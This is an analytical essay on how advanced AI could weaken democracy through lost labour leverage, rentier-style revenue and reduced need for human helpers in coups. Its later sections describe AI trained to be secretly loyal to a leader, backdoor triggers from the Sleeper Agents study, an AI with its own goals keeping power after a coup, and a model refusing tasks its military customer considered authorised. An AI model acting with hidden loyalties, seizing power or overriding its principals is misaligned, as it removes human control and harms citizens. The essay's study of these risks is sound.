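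If there is a limit to how complex the tasks people can do are, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, no matter how much people save and invest. In a scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. In a five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. In another scenario, a sudden burst of automation leaves many hard tasks to people. Wages still collapse, but they begin to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall to the cost of machine labor even if some tasks always remain for people.

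In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers will be able to do all useful work at some finite cost and that computing power will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as the arts and hospitality, which the economy can grow without. In his model, computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Output then becomes the sum of what computers and people produce, as in the last column of the strike table. A person earns at most what it would cost to do the same work with computers. As computing power grows, labour's share of income falls to zero.

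Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. However, Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of both.

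The two papers' apparent disagreement about wages comes mostly from their different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which people do all the work without any computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers begin with plenty of machines and, with the paper's parameter values, earn about 1.4 units of output each. After the collapse they earn 0.5, the same as they would earn with no machines. Restrepo's result therefore doesn't rule out a large pay cut for people who already work with modern equipment.

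The more important result for politics, common to the models, is that pay and leverage can move in opposite directions. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that in a competitive economy automation can raise wages while lowering the labour share, as long as the share is above a level that depends on how much capital each worker has. Rising wages do not guarantee that a strike would still disrupt the economy. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in his AGI economy "we would not be missed."

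### Would people keep some work for themselves?

Societies might reserve some jobs for people even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of them, labour would stay scarce and wages would keep growing. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London, expects people to prefer human artists, teachers and psychologists, and to feel morally obliged to keep humans involved in medicine and politics. Susskind accepts that these preferences may change as AI improves. Restrepo doubts they would survive if AI did the work much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacks a human touch.

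Holding back automation also becomes more expensive over time. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start holding back automation after about 14 years. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up nearly all the output it could have had. Rival states that did not hold back would then have a growing advantage.

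Even if these jobs survive, most of them would give people income but little leverage. People may pay generously for live music and human therapists, but a government can keep functioning when musicians strike. Judges, lawmakers and police officers are different because their power comes from their authority to approve or refuse something and depends little on how much they produce. A country that wanted to preserve people's leverage would have to reserve jobs like these for humans, and they may not be the jobs that customers would pay extra to have humans do.

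### What has happened to workers so far

The best data on American jobs shows little of this yet. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from the company ADP covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They find no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less-exposed occupations. The gap has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

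Researchers have observed the gap but dispute its cause. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. Similar results from two countries make a statistical accident less likely, but they don't rule out interest rates, which also rose in both countries that year. The gap has widened steadily since then, which is more consistent with an effect of AI than with a single shock, but doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

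Acemoglu sees little evidence that companies have widely adopted AI outside coding, and notes that employment in customer service has barely changed. That is compatible with the payroll data if companies are hiring fewer beginners and keeping their experienced staff. In that case, most of the workers whose absence would hurt an employer still have their jobs. The US labour share has been around 60% for over a century, according to data that Kulveit and colleagues cite, and at that level a strike by half the workforce would still be a catastrophe.

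Nobody has observed a loss of political leverage caused by AI. Recent strikes suggest that workers can still use their leverage against automation. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that prevents studios from treating AI-generated content as source material. American dockworkers struck in 2024 and, as Dorrell reports, won protection against fully automated equipment, although employers rejected a total ban on automation. Both groups acted while employers still needed them. It would be clear evidence of a loss if strikes failed in jobs AI can do while similar strikes succeeded elsewhere, or if governments started to ignore groups they used to bargain with.

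### Votes, ownership and spending

Pensioners show that a group can have political power without economic leverage of its own, as long as elections decide who governs. They produce little that they could withhold, yet governments in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions, largely because older people vote. But pensioners live among workers, who have parents to support and expect to retire themselves, and whose leverage may help protect the system pensioners benefit from. Their case therefore doesn't show what would happen if almost everyone lacked such leverage.

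Votes could also slow automation before people lose their leverage. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, by Jacobs and Zamparelli, presents a model in which households that live mainly on wages want less automation than those that live on capital. When wealth is more concentrated than labour, one person, one vote produces less automation than a competitive market would, while one dollar, one vote may produce too much. The gap between the two voting systems widens as wealth becomes more concentrated, which implies that the wealthy gain more from weakening democracy as their share of wealth grows. The model supports the idea that votes give people leverage, but it assumes that governments do what the median voter wants.

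Owning capital would give people an income that doesn't depend on a job, and shareholders can vote on how companies behave. Ownership is now very unequal. In Britain, the highest-income groups hold the most wealth and get the smallest share of their income from wages, according to an International Monetary Fund study that Dorrell cites, so they would gain most if AI shifted income from work to capital. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Broad ownership of this kind would be harder to take away than a benefit payment, but only if courts enforced the owners' rights.

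Spending is the least independent of the three. A boycott hurts a company only if the boycotters have money and the company needs their business. The state can stop paying people who rely on it for income, and consumers have little leverage over companies that sell mainly to governments and other AI-run businesses.

### Acemoglu's argument about shared prosperity

Citizens have leverage when rulers have something to fear from them. Acemoglu's 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, instead emphasises what citizens get out of the system. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he says that shared prosperity holds liberal democracy together and is its main promise. That bargain broke down as the economy became postindustrial. Inequality grew, educated voters took over the centre-left, and much of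 the working class moved to the right. He doubts that liberal democracy could survive if 50 to 70% of people were jobless and felt dispensable.

This account can explain why support for democracy might weaken while governments still need workers, which leverage alone cannot explain. Mass unemployment has also preceded democratic breakdown. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power. But American unemployment was around 25% that year and democracy survived, so mass unemployment endangers democracy but does not always end it. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more hopeful than Acemoglu. He expects AI to increase social tensions in rich democracies but thinks economic growth and a capable government may reduce the damage.

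The two ideas suggest different remedies. If prosperity is the problem, a generous income for everyone might solve much of it, although Acemoglu also emphasises dignity at work, which money can't replace. If leverage is the problem, payments are not enough because the government can stop them. Acemoglu's preferred policy, "pro-worker AI", would help with both by favouring tools that make workers more effective and giving workers a stronger voice. This policy is easiest to defend while people and AI together do better work than AI alone. Once they don't, each job kept for a person reduces output, and a government has to decide whether citizens' leverage is worth the lost output.

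## Will governments answer to people whose taxes they do not need?

Taxes give citizens another source of leverage. A government funded by its people's taxes needs them to earn money and to pay without too much resistance, so it has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken. Oil states are the closest precedent. Since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been less likely than other dictatorships to become democracies, but there is little evidence that oil brings down existing democracies.

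### Taxes in exchange for a say

Many historians trace representative government in England and France to rulers' attempts to raise taxes. Collecting money from people who resist is slow and expensive, and people who pay want a say in how the ruler spends it. A rentier state avoids this bargain because it gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxes.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) explains several ways oil money could hold back democracy. A government with oil can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand that it account for its spending. It can buy support with jobs and favours, stop independent groups from forming, and pay for more soldiers and police. Oil-based growth may also fail to produce the educated, specialised workforce that gives people bargaining power elsewhere.

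The evidence for the tax bargain is mixed. Laurie Brand, whose research Ross cites, found that Jordanians pressed harder for representation after foreign aid to the government and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But John Waterbury, another Middle East specialist, found that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but not demands for democratic government.

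### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply rentier-state theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on taxes gains when its citizens become more productive, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Technology companies offer free meals and laundry because they compete for engineers.

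Drago and Laine expect the first reason to disappear once AI can do people's jobs faster and more cheaply. Companies would replace workers with AI, so company income would no longer depend on what people produce. Governments would then collect less tax on wages and more from the companies that make or use AI. Educating a child would no longer increase future tax revenue, so governments would get a better return from data centres and power plants than from schools. People without wages would also stop being useful customers. Parents might still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that the government would have no financial reason to pay them.

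This account of financial incentives is plausible, but votes can protect people who bring in little revenue, as they do pensioners. The curse can therefore affect a democracy only if its government can also ignore elections. Drago and Laine believe lost income would lead to lost political power, and the oil evidence can help test that step.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. No government yet depends on AI as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, so the intelligence curse is a conjecture.

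### What oil has done to democracy

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured oil dependence as the value of fuel exports relative to GDP, and rated each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He controlled for income per head, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. A one-standard-deviation increase in oil dependence lowered the democracy score by 0.49 points over five years. A country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 lost about 1.5 points.

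Exports of food and other farm products had no such harmful effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs far more people than oil does and brings less money directly to the state. But taxes explain only part of the oil effect. When Ross controlled for the share of government revenue that came from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one.

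A more serious problem is that countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways that are hard to measure. One solution is to compare each country only with itself, before and after its oil income changes. When Ross did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a similar comparison using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no tendency for oil or other resources to prevent democracy. They concluded that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

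Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that most of those two centuries reveal nothing about oil states. No country produced $100 of oil per person a year (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and the profits began going to the state.

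Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the others were five times as likely to become democracies. The effect remained when they compared each country with itself over time. They also criticised Haber and Menaldo for noting that oil states had grown more democratic without asking how much faster other states had done so.

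Ross was defending his earlier conclusion, but the reply is convincing on timing because it uses the critics' data and a similar method. It supports a narrower claim than the original, which is that oil seems to have kept dictators in power once their governments controlled the income, while many other dictatorships were falling. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, likewise suggest that the effect may exist only in certain times or places. They note that the United States and Canada stayed democratic as they grew rich partly on resources, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

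Governments with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Drago and Laine take this comparison from research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. People in such a state can therefore live much better without gaining any more say in how they are governed.

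### Does it help to be a democracy first?

Norway found oil after more than 60 years as a stable democracy. It now has a public investment fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who advised the finance ministry, credits institutions that already worked when Norway found oil, including an honest bureaucracy, effective courts and a critical press. He doubts that countries without them could easily copy Norway.

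*The Political Resource Curse* (2014) supports this with broader evidence from 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. It examines dictatorships and democracies separately, which many studies do not. Greater dependence on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democracies but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Ross's results are consistent with this. In his model, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per head is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

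This is the best reason to doubt that AI income would end democracy in rich countries, but about 70% of the Norwegian government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and the country still needs its people to work. Norway's democracy has managed a windfall on top of an ordinary economy, so we can't infer from it what would happen if the windfall replaced that economy. Norway also had strong institutions before the money arrived, whereas those of the United States, where much of the AI industry is based, have recently weakened.

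### How AI differs from oil

Oil brings in money without replacing the other taxable work people do, but AI could take over that work. Drago and Laine add that oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Both differences would make an intelligence curse worse than the oil curse.

Competition, however, could keep AI from concentrating income the way oil does. Oil exporters can agree to limit supply and keep prices high, but AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other and with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. If competition keeps prices close to costs, most of the gains will go to the many businesses and people who use AI, and no small group of companies will be able to fund the state. Drago and Laine instead expect AI companies to take a cut of all economic activity. The outcome depends on how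 far the best models stay ahead of cheaper ones.

AI also needs constant reinvestment. An oil field can produce for decades once the wells are in place, but an AI company that stops buying chips and training new models soon falls behind. This spending reduces the profit a government can tax. It also means the company and the government still need skilled people, at least until AI can do the research and build the data centres.

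A government can tax oil heavily because companies cannot move the deposits to another country. Data centres are also hard to move, but an AI company can transfer ownership of its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and report its profits there. A country that taxes AI to support its citizens could also lose investment to countries that do not tax it.

Finally, private companies own most advanced AI. This matters because Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hold back democracy only after governments took the profits from private companies. As long as AI companies keep most of their profits, the state does not become a rentier state. Citizens may still lose influence, but they would lose it to the companies' owners.

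### How much revenue would disappear?

The US income tax covers both wages and investment income, so the federal budget does not show how much revenue comes from taxes on work. For illustration, suppose that two-thirds of federal revenue comes from taxes on work, that federal taxes take 20.6% of national income (the average rate for households in 2022), and that workers receive 60% of national income. The average federal tax rate on pay would then be about 23%.

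If labour's share of income falls, owners of capital receive the income that workers lose, and the government can still tax it. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate that the federal government would collect about 15% of new capital income from AI under current law. They average a low rate on ordinary new investments with a higher rate on existing assets and unusually large profits, then lower the result to account for tax evasion. The table uses their 15% rate and holds total income constant.

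| Labour share of income | Taxes on work lost, as a share of all revenue | Revenue lost after taxing the extra capital income | Share of remaining revenue that comes from work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| 40% | 22% | 8% | 48% |
| 20% | 44% | 15% | 26% |
| 5% | 61% | 21% | 7% |

Even if workers receive only 5% of income, the government keeps almost four-fifths of its revenue, but hardly any of it comes from work. An economy about 27% larger would make up the loss without making the government more dependent on workers. The size of the loss depends on the assumption that taxes on work supply two-thirds of revenue today. When workers receive 40% of income, the net loss is 2% if those taxes supply half of today's revenue, and 12% if they supply four-fifths.

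Dynan and colleagues consider more moderate changes in detail, comparing four scenarios with official projections that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 39% of GDP lower |
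| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 49% lower |
| Workers lose jobs and new jobs appear | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | 49% lower |
| Capital owners gain and many jobs disappear for good | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49% lower |

AI improves the federal budget in all four scenarios. In the last, AI adds twice as much to economic growth as in the two before it, but debt falls by no more because the government taxes capital so lightly. If the government taxed the extra income at 25.9%, the average rate for the richest fifth of households, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

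These results come from a model and are of little use for predicting the effects of full automation. Even in the last scenario, where the economy ends up 35% larger and all the extra income goes to capital, workers who began with 60% of income would still have about 44%. The improvement also depends on how much the government spends on people. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, for example because Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise only with prices. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this, since Congress has usually kept much of its spending in line with economic growth. If they are right, citizens would get a share of AI's gains through their votes, whether or not the government needed their taxes.

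### Proposals to tax AI

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect the best tax to change as AI advances. In a first stage, workers' share of income falls but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so they recommend taxing consumption. In a second stage, AI systems also consume a large part of it, and governments would have to tax AI capital directly. They calculate that a government can raise at most (1−α)/(1+ε(1−α)) of GDP from taxes on labour, where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1, this maximum falls from 37.5% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income to 4.8% when they receive 5%.

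Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a consumption tax on AI. A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and developers often charge by the token. A 10% token tax would add ten cents to each dollar a customer spends on tokens. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit. Cloud companies would check the developers' token counts. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system directly.

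Irwin and colleagues would apply their token tax only to AI services sold to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would therefore pay no token tax, and the government would lose the payroll taxes on the clerks' wages. Taxing business use would close this gap but make useful tools more expensive. Companies that run models on their own computers are also harder to monitor, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

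Dynan and colleagues also discuss simpler options, such as higher taxes on corporate profits and large inheritances. These would work even if nobody could agree on what counts as an AI company. But taxes on capital would raise less money and harm growth more if countries did not cooperate, because investors can move their money abroad.

### Who would the government depend on?

Higher taxes on a few AI companies could pay for schools and pensions, but the government would then depend on those companies rather than on the people who use these services. A few large taxpayers can coordinate more easily than millions of small ones, and they can threaten to invest elsewhere. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar were more accountable to local merchants before oil than afterwards, according to research by Jill Crystal that Ross cites. This suggests that rulers who depend on a small group answer to that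 group, which falls far short of democratic accountability to all citizens.

A government could escape this dependence by taking over the companies, as oil states did in the 1970s. It would then own the source of its income and no longer depend on the companies' owners or on taxpayers. Andersen and Ross's evidence gives reason to worry about a dictatorship doing this. In a democracy, the result would depend on whether elections still decided who controlled the money.

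If most people lived on government payments, as they might under Korinek and Lockwood's proposal for a universal income funded by consumption taxes, the state would only be taking back some of its own money when it taxed their purchases. It would therefore not depend on them for revenue, even though they paid tax whenever they bought something.

Public ownership has a similar problem if the state controls the investments. Dynan and colleagues describe an alternative in which each citizen has an individual account holding shares. If citizens own these shares outright, the government has to tax them to get at the returns, which restores some of its reason to answer to them. Dynan and colleagues also expect ownership to be harder to reverse than a tax rate, which a narrow majority in Congress can change. The protection is weaker if the accounts hold only claims on a state fund and citizens cannot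 sell or control those claims.

Norway's experience suggests setting up such arrangements before the money arrives. Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence could rule out some policies, because the owners of AI would be more powerful by then. They suggest starting with small public purchases of shares, or passing a law that starts the purchases automatically once capital's share of national income reaches a certain level. Congress could still repeal that law, and the owners would have the most money to lobby for repeal just as the purchases were due to begin.

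## Does seizing and holding power still need many helpers?

A ruler who needs nobody's labour or taxes still needs people to carry out orders. Soldiers, police and officials can refuse, delay or report orders, and coups have failed because they did. AI now does some of the analysis and planning behind military orders, but nobody has shown that a government could arrest its opponents or hold a capital without people. If machines could do that work, citizens would lose a protection that does not depend on their economic value.

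### How refusal stops a coup

A coup has to stay secret until it starts, which is harder when more people know about it. Suppose each person in a plot has a 2% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. A plot of 10 people then stays secret 82% of the time, and a plot of 100 only 13%. The 2% is invented, and real plotters choose people they trust, but a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to hide.

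One refusal seldom stops a coup that has already begun, but a handful of visible refusals can spread, because soldiers watch each other and few want to join a coup that looks likely to fail.

The plotters of the August 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. On paper they commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the parliament building. Some tank crews sided with the crowd, and the KGB's elite Alpha unit did not storm the building. The coup collapsed on its third day.

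On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, but that he had not obeyed. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

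The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones, and that success was much more likely when members of the security forces defected. Soldiers also desert rulers who are already losing, so this pattern probably exaggerates how much defections matter. Chenoweth later reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, which suggests that governments were getting better at defeating such campaigns even before advanced AI.

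Refusing orders often fails to stop a ruler. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese government imprisoned him and used other commanders. A refusal protects people only if the ruler cannot quickly replace whoever refuses. Conscription does not prevent coups, and the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded.

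### Helpers that do not refuse

AI could make human helpers much easier to replace. *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), describes several ways a small group might exploit this. One is to use AI that is loyal to a leader instead of to the law. A head of state who replaced officers and officials with such systems would no longer have to persuade people in those roles, and each replacement could look like ordinary modernisation.

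Someone with influence over an AI system's training could also make it secretly loyal to them, and an army or ministry that later adopted it would not know whose orders the system would follow in a crisis. A third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. The heads of an AI company might then be in as good a position to seize power as a president or a general.

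Copies of the same AI model also behave more alike than people do. In 1991, each Soviet officer decided for himself whether to obey, and not all of them did. If a single model controlled thousands of machines and one copy obeyed an order, the others probably would too. This uniformity could also work against a ruler, because if the model refused an order, no other copy would be willing to carry it out. The outcome would depend on how the developers had trained the model and who could retrain it.

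An AI-enabled coup remains hypothetical, since nobody has attempted one and current AI cannot replace most soldiers or officials. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some experimental evidence that AI models can have hidden behaviours. Evan Hubinger and co-authors trained language models to behave differently when a prompt contained a trigger, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But following a trigger is much simpler than staying loyal to a person through months of varied work.

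A coup leader would also have to trust the AI. In a comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argues that such a coup would make it very easy for AI with goals of its own to take power, since few people would be left to control it. That might deter a cautious plotter. But many rulers in Treisman's history of democratisation badly misjudged their own position, and an overconfident plotter might take the risk, which would leave the public no better off if the AI then kept power.

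The people who supply machines with electricity, spare parts, chips and software updates could also refuse, but cutting off supplies takes time to stop them. Yoon's attempt lasted about six hours and the Moscow coup about three days, and machines with parts in stock could keep running for longer. The need for supplies is therefore a better check on holding power than on seizing it. It also works only if suppliers know what they are supporting and are willing to stop, and many dictatorships have had no trouble buying weapons abroad.

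### When software applies the rules

Governments also depend on civil officials, who decide whether a person gets a permit, owes a tax or qualifies for a benefit. Officials often have some discretion, which lets them sensibly handle cases the rules did not foresee. They can also question an instruction that seems unlawful. But the same discretion lets them take bribes, help their friends, or treat similar people differently.

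The differences can be very large. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum at Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and 88% with another. Software that applied one rule to everyone would remove that kind of luck. Technology can also reduce theft. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) tested biometric payment cards for benefits in a large randomised experiment in Andhra Pradesh, India. The cards made payments faster and reduced the amount that went missing, without making benefits harder to get.

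From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to find people who had supposedly received too much welfare. The software spread each person's yearly income evenly across two-week periods and compared the result with what the person had reported. This often produced false debts for people with irregular earnings, such as seasonal workers. Previously, officials had investigated differences between the two figures before demanding money. The government later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

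Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this way of calculating debts had no basis in law, but their superiors went ahead. Because the scheme was automated, the superiors did not also have to persuade thousands of caseworkers to demand money from people who might not owe it.

Using the examples of Dutch student grants and traffic fines, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) how automation moves discretion from the officials who deal with the public to the people who design the system. A right to have an official review each decision can restore much of what an individual loses. It does less to restrain a ruler, who now needs the cooperation of only a few designers to change how the state treats everyone.

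A language model could handle unusual cases better than Robodebt's simple arithmetic, but someone would still have to choose the values it applied. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges. When the law and earlier cases allow several answers, a judge has to weigh considerations such as fairness and policy, and gives reasons that guide later judges. A model that decided millions of benefit claims would need to do something similar. If a ministry could change the model's values privately, it could change the outcome of many cases without changing the law.

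### What armed forces have automated so far

AI already does some of the work of intelligence and planning staff. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic's Claude has reportedly been used across the US defence department and national security agencies for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In July 2025, the department gave Anthropic and three other American companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. By May 2026, it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems.

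The US military has also confirmed that it used AI tools in the Iran conflict, though it says people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Some weapons are partly autonomous too. In the war in Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves towards a target a person has chosen, even after jamming cuts the radio link.

None of this would have let Yoon clear the National Assembly without soldiers. Hitting a vehicle on a battlefield is very different from searching a building, telling lawmakers from their staff, and holding prisoners. But armies will have good military reasons to automate more of this work for use against foreign enemies, and a ruler could later use the same machines at home.

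### The dispute over Claude

In 2026, the US government punished Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military use had always prohibited both uses. In autumn 2025, the defence department told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

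At a meeting on February 24, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He said that unless Anthropic agreed within three days, he would declare it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or perhaps use an emergency production law to make it provide Claude without restrictions. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

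Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, although the department was free to choose another supplier. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

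The appeals court held that Anthropic's motives did not matter, though it had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", the Associated Press reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly and honestly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

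In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

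Each side can appeal to democratic principles. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but not Anthropic's leaders. If a company could decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, that would itself put public power in private hands. But a company that openly declines to sell something leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere, and the risk of severe punishment could discourage other suppliers from raising concerns.

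Anthropic's refusal was a weak check on the government. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. Other companies were willing to supply the military, so the government could remove Anthropic and turn to them. This put the company in a position more like General Xu's in 1989 than the Alpha unit's in 1991.

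### Could AI refuse unlawful orders?

If AI is going to replace soldiers and officials, developers could build it to refuse the orders that a conscientious person would refuse. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want AI agents to reject illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people the agents work for (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). They call AI that would break the law for its boss an "AI henchman". The idea comes from the law on employees and other human agents, who remain responsible for their own crimes even when following instructions. If governments used only law-following AI, it could refuse illegal orders as people can now, and might even do so more dependably.

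Legislators wrote most laws for human beings. Many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software, and some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at enormous speed or scale. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises both problems and suggests that the law may have to change.

A more serious problem is that people often disagree during a coup about what is lawful. The Moscow plotters claimed that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that the vice president had lawfully taken over. South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law in some circumstances, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had acted illegally. On the night of Yoon's declaration, AI that accepted the government's legal opinion would have obeyed him, while AI that relied on its own reading of the constitution would have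 had a power that no voter or legislature had given it.

A narrower rule might avoid some of this difficulty. Governments could require AI to refuse to help use force against a legislature or court unless somebody outside the executive approved. That would have covered Yoon's order without requiring AI to judge whether martial law was justified. But the rule would delay the response to a real emergency, such as gunmen attacking a parliament, so it would need an exception that a plotter could not easily exploit.

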